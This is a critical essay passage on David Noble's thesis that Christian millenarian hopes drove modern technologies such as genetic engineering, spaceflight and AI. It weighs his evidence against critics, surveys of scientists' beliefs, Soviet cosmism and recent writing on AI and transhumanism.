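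The idea of a co-creator differs from the doctrine of Erigena and Francis Bacon. They looked back to an Adam whose knowledge and dominion people could recover, while a co-creator may help to make things that never existed in Eden. Noble reconciles the two ideas by giving Adam a larger role. In an interview with Wild Duck Review, about a year after the book appeared, he describes a belief that Adam "participated in Creation" and understood how it worked. On that belief, making new life is another way to recover what Adam had. This reading is ingenious, but in Genesis God does the creating, and Adam names the animals and tends the garden.

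Many believers, however, opposed biotechnology. Hopkins, in *Protecting God from Science and Technology*, discusses religious critics who accuse it of intruding on God's domain. He suspects some of them fear that scientists really are stealing the powers that make God divine, and he argues that this fear makes God look like a rival superbeing. Scialabba says Noble's technologists saw themselves as fulfilling a divine plan, not encroaching on God's privileges, which was true of some of them. But Christian culture evidently gave people reasons to oppose genetic engineering as well as to pursue it, so the culture alone cannot explain why the work went ahead.

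The best-known dispute in this chapter is over the word "grail". A founder of the genome project spoke of a "vision of the grail", the sacred vessel of medieval legend, and Noble calls the remark "a sure sign of the enduring influence" of medieval Christian mythology. Thomas replies that Noble has mistaken a metaphor for reality. According to Trotter, Noble knew that the scientific community contained many Jews and atheists, and apparently thought this made the influence more impressive. Their presence could equally mean that the word had lost its connection with belief, as when an atheist calls a rulebook someone's bible.

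An essay on molecular biology in The New York Review of Books suggests why biologists might have liked such words. The field's pioneers had thought of themselves as revolutionaries. When their science became an "unchallenged orthodoxy", their metaphors changed to match their new sense of truth and power. They spoke, for example, of the "Central Dogma", the rule that genetic information passes from DNA and RNA into proteins and not back again. On this account, calling the genome a grail reflects the confidence of a successful profession. This seems more likely than Noble's explanation, since the founder would presumably have wanted the same sequencing done if he had called the genome a treasure map.

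### The germline and Richard Seed

By the time of the Wild Duck Review interview, Noble thought genetic engineering "the most potent and scary stuff" of all the technologies in his book, because scientists had become willing to discuss germline engineering. Somatic gene therapy changes only the patient, whereas germline engineering alters eggs, sperm or embryos, so descendants inherit the change. Noble says that while he was writing the book everyone treated the germline as a "moral firewall". Two years later he received a brochure for the UCLA conference, where Watson and other scientists from his book would discuss how to engineer it.

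He was right that the taboo had weakened, though it had not disappeared. In 2000 Eric Lander, whose team decoded the largest share of the genome, told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that he favoured "an absolute ban" on human germline gene therapy. He did not think it would necessarily always be wrong, but he wanted society to have to repeal a law before anyone could try it. According to The Nation, many scientists also objected to germline changes, but mostly because the technique was unsafe, and they would have opposed a legal ban.

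In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twin girls from human embryos he had edited with the gene-editing technique Crispr, as Undark's *Matthew Cobb on the Ethics of Genetic Engineering* (2023) recounts. Jennifer Doudna, one of Crispr's inventors, names heritable changes as her main concern in the Berggruen Institute's *The Humility of Bioscientists*. Noble's warning of the late 1990s therefore looks well founded, but one can share it without accepting his account of the motive.

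Noble relied on Richard Seed, a Chicago-area physicist who announced in January 1998 that he would clone human beings, as evidence of the motive. Noble carried a tape of Seed's radio interview to his lectures. Time's *Cloning's Kevorkian* quotes the central passage, in which Seed says that God made man in his own image and intended man to become one with him, and that cloning is "the first serious step in becoming one with God". Seed told CNN that people would eventually have an indefinite life span, and Associated Press (1998) reported his claim that cloning was the first step toward immortality.

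Seed comes closer to the medieval doctrine than anyone else in Noble's chapters on life and intelligence. He begins with the divine likeness and expects a technology to complete it. But he did not have that technology, which weakens him as an example for Noble. He also lacked financing, and the bioethicist Arthur Caplan said he had as much chance of cloning a human "as my Uncle Morty does". Ian Wilmut, who had actually cloned a sheep, warned that it took 277 attempts to produce Dolly and that a quarter of his lambs had died within days of birth.

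Other Christians also objected to Seed's claims. In Religion News Service's *Religious experts, groups express dismay at cloning* (1998), two theologians call such statements outrageous, and Methodist agencies in the United States and Britain denounce the plan, although Seed was a Methodist. One of the theologians, the Lutheran Ted Peters, worried that parents would use cloning to order a perfect child, and said God loves people "regardless of our genes", but he did not think cloning violated a sacred plan for reproduction. The Christian Research Institute's *Richard Seed's Preposterous Plan* dismisses Seed's "farcical metaphysical views". Seed shows that a modern person could hold the belief Noble describes, but he is poor evidence that geneticists or churches shared it.

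Noble also connects cloning with his argument about gender. The tradition's ideal was Adam before Eve, and Trotter reports that Noble saw cloning as an attempt to make reproduction a "chaste male affair". Trotter objects that women could use cloning to reproduce without men. Dolly the sheep supports this objection, since she was cloned from one ewe's cell and another ewe's egg, and a third ewe carried her.

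### Restored, improved or replaced

Noble connects these projects through the idea of a birthright. If Adam was immortal and shared in the Creation, his descendants can look for that immortality in a computer and that creative power in a laboratory. Notes on a lecture Noble gave in Seattle in 1998, posted on the blog Speed of Creativity, record a line about human beings downloading their minds into machines "to achieve a rightful immortality". The word "rightful" is important because believing that humanity once had immortality and should get it back might make someone a follower of Erigena, while merely wanting not to die would not.

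Noble finds the wish to leave the body in J. D. Bernal, a British scientist who wrote in 1929 that man would eventually have to choose between his body and his life, and added, "After all it is the brain that counts." Bernal was a Marxist, but he named his book *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* after the traditional Christian list of the soul's enemies, so Noble has some reason to connect this wish with Christianity.

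Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed that if a computer could run the pattern of a person's mind, the person could store copies in many places, so an accident would destroy only one of them. "With enough dispersed copies, our permanent death would be unlikely," he wrote. The argument works only if a copy of a person is that same person, not just someone very similar. Moravec also imagined a civilisation that spreads out from the sun and turns lifeless matter into mind, ending in "an eternity of pure cerebration", which sounds like a vision of heaven without God.

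Noble compares the machine to Christ's resurrected body: "Christ was resurrected in a new body; why not a machine?" But in Christian teaching God raises the dead and gives them bodies again, while Moravec expects engineers to make a particular body unnecessary. The Frailest Thing therefore classifies the religion of technology as a Christian heresy.

Earl Cox and Rudy Rucker take the most extreme positions, but they differ on what should become of humans. Cox predicted that humans would themselves become posthuman, using technology to "change into something else altogether" and so escape the human condition. Rucker, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought it humanity's "manifest destiny" to "pass the torch of life and intelligence on to the computer". His remark does not imply that humans would survive.

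Noble tends to treat all of this as the pursuit of Adam's perfection, but the aims differ. Restoring Adam means returning to a known standard, so the work would be finished when people reached it, whereas improving human beings has no such stopping point. The Princeton biologist Lee Silver suggests that any trait found in another creature could in principle be added to the human genome, and Leonard Glantz of Boston University asked "why not?" about gills and wings, which Adam did not have. And if computers replace human beings, Adam's line ends without regaining his perfection.

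Noble's best answer is historical. Stalder explains that in Noble's account, seventeenth-century scientists "raised their eyes from Adam to his Father" and began to seek the mind of the Creator. After that, a technologist could imitate God by making a new Adam, whether an engineered child or a thinking machine, instead of trying to become one. This makes the argument coherent, but it requires a large change in the doctrine. Erigena hoped to recover God's image in himself, and Thomas points out that orthodox Christians would have thought it presumptuous at best and diabolical at worst to try to take over God's powers.

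The idea that humanity will make its own successors also has a history outside the church. *The Next Evolution* traces it through writers such as Samuel Butler and Karel Čapek, most of whom thought increasingly intelligent machines would evolve whether people wanted them or not. Some welcomed this, because machines could carry on after humanity was extinct. Rucker could have taken his image of the torch from these writers as easily as from Joachim of Fiore.

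Later readers often describe the people in these chapters as transhumanists. The word does not appear in the passages that Noble's reviewers quote, and the phrase "the gospel of transhumanism" in The Frailest Thing is the blog's own. The movement did exist at the time. Hibbert (1998), *Dr. Seed on becoming god-like*, is a message to the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group. It passed on Seed's words about becoming more like God with the comment "What wonderful rhetoric!"

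## Did religion drive these technologies? The critics and the evidence

Barnes suspects that much of the religious language in Noble's book was rhetoric, which people used to defend work they already wanted to do.

### Motive or justification

Barnes thinks Christian innovators often needed such a defence. Some of the late medieval thinkers most interested in technology and science were accused of irreligion and had to explain why their work was godly. A treatise that praises the useful arts as a way back to Eden may therefore have been written to answer critics, which would make it weak evidence of why its author took up those arts. Barnes concludes that people justify technology in whatever terms suit their times, religious or not. This fits the modern half of Noble's book fairly well, since devout rocket engineers and mostly unbelieving artificial life researchers both pursued their technologies.

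Noble could reasonably reply that a justification can also be a cause. If Christians hesitate to do something because it seems worldly, an argument that God approves of it will lead more of them to do it. In a well-known argument of this kind, the sociologist Max Weber claimed that Calvinists' fear of damnation led them to work hard and save, which supplied capital for the modern economy. But Weber distinguished between kinds of Christian, and Stalder finds it strange that Noble ignores him and treats all strands of Christianity alike. Noble could have asked whether Christians who believed in the recovery of Adam's powers invented more than those who did not. Thomas briefly makes a comparison like this for the seventeenth century, and doubts that Bacon's Puritan followers achieved much more of practical use than scientists in France and the Netherlands, who had no millenarian hopes.

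The historian Kendrick Oliver tests Noble's argument about spaceflight much more fully in *To Touch the Face of God* (2012), which covers religion and the American space programme from 1957 to 1975. According to Patheos' *The Religious History of the Space Race*, Oliver used diaries, letters and other private papers from NASA's archives as well as public statements. He agrees with Noble that NASA was "no bastion of secularism", but finds that faith was "rarely an inspiration for the project of spaceflight" and mattered "mostly as a source of validation". Even among the religious men he studied, faith seemed to have little to do with their choice of career or daily work.

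Oliver, in *The Apollo 8 Genesis reading and religion in the space age*, answers Noble by name. He accepts that von Braun sometimes gave spaceflight a millennial purpose, but sees little evidence that strong religious convictions guided the efforts of James Webb, Thomas Paine or Robert Gilruth, the head of the Houston centre, to land a man on the Moon. The lack of such evidence for Webb is a serious gap in Noble's case, because Webb ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, when it did most of the work for Apollo. Fletcher, the Mormon administrator whom Noble emphasises, took over only in 1971, after the first landings.

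Oliver also found large differences between places. Church and space centre may have blended together in Huntsville, but a pastor near Cape Canaveral recalled that people all over the country knew his town as a "fast" place. In Houston, Patheos reports, space families turned to churches for company and moral support because the work put such a strain on home life. That strain may be another explanation for some of the Bible-study groups and new congregations that Noble's witnesses describe.

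Oliver and Noble also differ over the public's reaction to O'Hair's lawsuit. Noble stresses that NASA's leaders encouraged a show of support. Oliver counts more than eight million letters and signatures between January 1969 and the summer of 1975, and he thinks the campaign was grass-roots, although some NASA staff took part. One religious radio network set out to collect 100,000 letters and delivered two and a half million signatures. Many petitioners apparently feared that NASA would defend Christian speech only half-heartedly. The campaign helps Noble because it is good evidence that a large part of the public wanted spaceflight to be Christian, but it does little to show that NASA's leaders wanted this too.

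Private papers don't always show what people believed. Professing faith was socially useful in 1950s America, so some people probably did it insincerely. But many mainline Protestants kept religion out of their working lives, so an engineer whose letters never mention God may still have been a believer. Oliver's conclusion is therefore safer as an account of NASA's decisions, which were documented, than of its engineers' private hopes.

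### How many believed

Thomas complains that Noble's claims about the beliefs of technologists have "no statistical foundation". Barnes concedes that many space engineers and astronauts were clearly religious, but asks what proportion connected their religion with their work. He asks the same about everyone who proposed, funded or carried out the genetics projects.

Surveys of scientists only partly answer the question. In one published in *Nature* in 1997, the year of Noble's book, Edward Larson and Larry Witham asked American biologists, physicists and mathematicians whether they believed in a God who answers prayer. About 40 per cent said yes, nearly the same share as the psychologist James Leuba had found in 1914. A year later Larson and Witham reported that only 7 per cent of members of the National Academy of Sciences, a much more select group, believed. In 2009 the Pew Research Center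 found that 33 per cent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science believed in God and another 18 per cent in some higher power. Among the American public, the figures were 83 and 12 per cent.

Thomas says the predominant tone of the scientific community is "atheistic or agnostic". That seems right about its most eminent members and somewhat overstated about the rest. If a third of ordinary scientists believe in God, Noble could find devout people in almost any large project, so their presence is weak evidence that a project was special. None of these surveys asked about the much more specific belief that technology will restore what Adam lost. They also didn't single out engineers, who are Noble's main subject in the space chapter, so the space programme could well have been as Christian as his witnesses said.

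American public opinion does not fit Noble's thesis very well either. The Space Review's *Space exploration as religious experience* describes the political scientist Joshua Ambrosius's work on surveys that asked Americans about both their religion and their attitudes to space. In a 2015 article, he found that evangelical Protestants supported space exploration less than other Americans did. If the hope of ascending to heaven made people support spaceflight, one would expect evangelicals to be among its strongest supporters.

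Noble can answer that counting professed believers is the wrong test, because the old myths influence people "consciously or not". Thomas calls this a nebulous proposition and says Noble's argument becomes "virtually self-confirming", since Noble treats any attempt to improve the world as a religious effort to overcome the Fall.

But a religious belief can shape someone's work even after they have lost it. Brooke (2005), in *Visions of Perfectibility*, gives the example of Charles Darwin, who admitted that he had not escaped the influence of his former belief that each species was purposely created. It had led him to assume that nearly every detail of an animal's structure must be useful, and so to attribute too much to natural selection. Darwin's case is convincing because he made a specific mistake that his evidence did not require, and he later traced it to the old belief.

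Noble would need similar evidence, such as a design or budget decision that makes sense only if the people responsible had absorbed the story of Adam. His claim would also have to be falsifiable. It would be weakened if people from cultures without that story pursued the same projects just as eagerly, or if a programme shrank as soon as its secular purpose had gone.

### Money, and the countries Noble left out

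Apollo comes close to that last test. The United States beat the Soviet Union to the Moon in July 1969, and NASA then cancelled three planned landings and flew its last lunar mission in December 1972. Someone who thought humanity's redemption depended on leaving the earth is unlikely to have been satisfied with six short visits. Noble could reply that politicians stopped Apollo against the engineers' wishes. That is largely true, but it also shows that politicians, rather than engineers, decided the program's future.

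Noble's earlier book *Forces of Production*, as the Los Angeles Times reviewer recalls, treated power as the decisive consideration. Thomas points out that in *The Religion of Technology* Noble concedes in passing that military and political pressures account for the huge spending on nuclear power, artificial intelligence and space, and that pharmaceutical companies financed bioengineering. Noble does not explore what this means for his thesis. Trotter, who reviewed the book for an anarchist magazine, likewise complains that Noble makes no effort to connect his thesis with a critique of capital.

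Stalder is more generous and describes the book as completing Noble's move from the material forces behind technology to the cultural ones. On this reading, the two explanations can work together. Governments and companies decide what to pay for, but engineers decide what to propose, and an engineer with a religious dream may spend decades looking for a patron. Von Braun's career fits this reasonably well, except that he converted late. But patrons reject many proposals, as NASA did with the self-replicating lunar factory, and they can usually find someone else to build what they want. Religion might then explain who volunteered for the work, but not why it went ahead.

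The Soviet space programme is a harder case for Noble, since an officially atheist state reached space first. His best answer may be Russian cosmism, which he apparently did not use. Its founder, Nikolai Fyodorov (1829–1903), was a Moscow librarian and an Orthodox Christian. He taught that humanity's "common task" was to resurrect all its dead ancestors by scientific means and to settle other planets to make room for them. In the 1870s he helped the teenage Konstantin Tsiolkovsky with his reading. Tsiolkovsky later worked out the basic equation of rocket flight and became a Soviet hero. In *Imagining the Cosmos* (2008), the historian Asif Siddiqi traces the Russian enthusiasm for spaceflight in the 1920s partly to mystical ideas of this kind.

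This supports Noble's claim that religious hopes can inspire spaceflight. Fyodorov took salvation by technology more literally than almost anyone at NASA. But he belonged to the Eastern Church, and the doctrine Noble traces descends through Latin Christians such as Erigena and Joachim of Fiore. If much the same dream could develop in Orthodox Russia, the medieval Western tradition was not necessary for it. It is also unclear how much Tsiolkovsky took from Fyodorov, and Tsiolkovsky's own philosophy, in which even atoms could feel, was far from Orthodox. The rocket that carried Gagarin was a modified missile that the Soviet state had funded to deliver a hydrogen bomb to the United States. Cosmism seems to explain why some early enthusiasts pursued spaceflight, much as von Braun's faith may explain why he did.

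Thomas's other foreign example is Japan. Christian millenarianism hardly explains Japanese inventiveness. Noble could reply that Japan industrialised by importing technology that the religious impulse had already helped produce in the West. That would preserve his account of where modern technology came from, but it also implies that people can keep inventing at a high rate without the religion, which is a problem for his claim that religion still drives technological development.

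### What counts as religion

The reviewer Thomas counted at least five meanings of "the religion of technology". The people in Noble's modern examples are spread across these meanings and had little in common except enthusiasm for a technology. Seed and von Braun come closest to the medieval doctrine, while Medaris and Collins were Christians who believed that God favoured their work. The planners of the lunar factory had a secular wish to make life easier, and the programmer who called himself God claimed powers that Christians reserve for their Creator.

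Brooke, a historian of science and religion, is more sympathetic to Noble's general idea. He argues that secular ideals of perfection have often come from sacred ones, and that secular people often fail to notice this. But he warns against equating the two. The sixteenth-century mystic Teresa of Avila thought perfection meant giving oneself wholly to God, and Brooke doubts she would have wanted genetic enhancement.

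Brooke also quotes a prophecy by Samuel Hartlib, one of Noble's Baconians, that people will find a tree of life when Christ returns and be free from death. Hartlib adds that physicians' medicine will then "be worth nothing". Brooke thinks later writers could easily turn this into a secular utopia, but Hartlib himself did not expect doctors to abolish death.

Steinhart (2012), in *Digital Theology*, examines the hopes of Moravec, the physicist Frank Tipler and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He cites Noble and agrees that these hopes resemble post-millenarian Christianity, in which Christ returns only after a long golden age that people have helped to build. Kurzweil's Singularity, the point at which machines become intelligent enough to solve all human problems, replaces the Rapture and is followed by an age of extreme prosperity. But Steinhart stresses that this system of belief is usually "resolutely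 atheistic and naturalistic", and that technology does everything in it that Christians expect God to do. He thinks dismissing the system as a Christian heresy is superficial, and considers it a distinct religious system that may compete with others.

Steinhart also denies that these writers despise the body. They reject Descartes's separate soul and think of the mind as the body's pattern of information processing, related to the body roughly as a ball's shape is to the ball. The same pattern could exist in a different body but not without one. They want a body that does not fall ill or die. Noble could still point out that, in Steinhart's summary, people eventually live as software in virtual worlds, which is not what most people mean by having a body.

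Brooke reports the theologian Janet Martin Soskice's argument that secular visions of perfection benefit only those lucky enough to be alive when it arrives, while Christians hope that God will make good the suffering of all history. This distinction fits Benjamin Franklin, who regretted that he had been born too soon to see science cure old age. It does not fit Moravec and Tipler, who imagine a future computer that reconstructs every person who has ever lived, or Fyodorov, who wanted to raise the dead with science. In these cases Noble seems right that a specifically Christian hope has survived, even where its holders no longer believe in God.

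A looser definition of religion would let Noble count many more people as religious. Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, follow the philosopher William James, who defined religion by individuals' experiences of whatever they consider divine. By that definition, an atheist who feels transcendence in virtual reality might count as religious. This supports Noble's use of the word "religion" but not his history, because someone can have such a feeling without knowing the story of Adam.

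### From motive to harm

Noble's political conclusion depends on his account of motives. In the central passage, quoted by Stalder, Noble says these technologies have not met basic human needs because "they have never really been about meeting them". He argues that their makers aimed to transcend mortal life, and that people "inspired more by prophets than by profits" will see no lasting importance in mortals or the earth. He also describes technologists as an elite with a private language, servile toward the states that fund them.

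The premise is too strong, since satellites warn people of hurricanes and genetically engineered bacteria have made insulin for diabetics since the 1980s. Even if the premise about motives were true, the conclusion would not follow, because people can set out to do one thing and achieve another. Religious motives can also include meeting human needs, as Francis Bacon's did. Barnes notes that liberation theologians, who put the poor first, celebrate the control of disease and the production of enough food. The editors who put *The Ascent of the Saints* online present Noble's space engineers as witnesses to "a serious religious sense", so his evidence of faith evidently does not show by itself that the faith did harm.

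A narrower version of the argument, that motives affect priorities, is more convincing. Someone who believes that humanity's real future lies off the earth, or outside the body, may direct money and talent there that could have gone to clean water. This could be true of crewed spaceflight, but a government that sent people to the Moon for prestige would divert resources in the same way. Trotter notes that Noble wants to redirect technology toward "more worldly and humane ends" but says very little about how. Thomas rejects most of the thesis but shares the worry, and thinks Noble has drawn attention to the power of people who combine sophisticated technical skills with unsophisticated moral and religious assumptions.

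### The argument since 2024

Recent writers have mostly applied similar ideas to computing and to hopes of immortality. Labowe-Stoll's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI* is probably the closest to Noble. She tells much the same story about thinking machines and argues that among unbelieving pioneers "the theology may disappear, but the structure persists". She also repeats his conclusion about needs, saying that AI's benefits were never what drove it. Her argument has the same weakness as Noble's "consciously or not", because people can want to avoid death without any particular religious structure.

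In *Networks, Cryptography, and the Next World to Come*, Pucheu (2024) argues that Americans mix religious, political and scientific speech so freely that European observers often mistake all of it for sincere faith. For instance, one cryptocurrency entrepreneur founded a church that Pucheu regards as a kind of religious trolling. Pucheu does trace a real millenarian tradition from the telegraph to the Extropians, who hoped for space colonies and posthuman descendants. But one Extropian said that the purpose he saw in the universe was internal to it and did not come from a god.

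Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, reviews Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, a critical book about technologists who hope for endless life in space. Farrell compares these technologists to Renaissance alchemists and considers whether their visions made the first breakthroughs in AI possible, as Weber thought Calvinism had helped capitalism. He answers "perhaps" and then "Perhaps not", which is more doubt about causes than Noble usually expresses.

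Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, changes the political question to who would be saved. If only the rich could upload their minds or leave the planet, that would be unfair whatever the inventors' motives, so this objection is stronger than Noble's. Thelot is less persuasive in suggesting that warnings about AI matter less for policy because they resemble old prophecies, since a forecast can resemble the Book of Revelation and still be correct.

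In *Artificial Religion*, Coeckelbergh (2026) attributes the way people relate to AI to both Western religious culture and "universal existential aspirations". Such aspirations would help explain why people with no Christian background also want to live forever or build minds like their own. But if those wishes are universal, the story of Adam explains only the form they took in the West, not why people have them.
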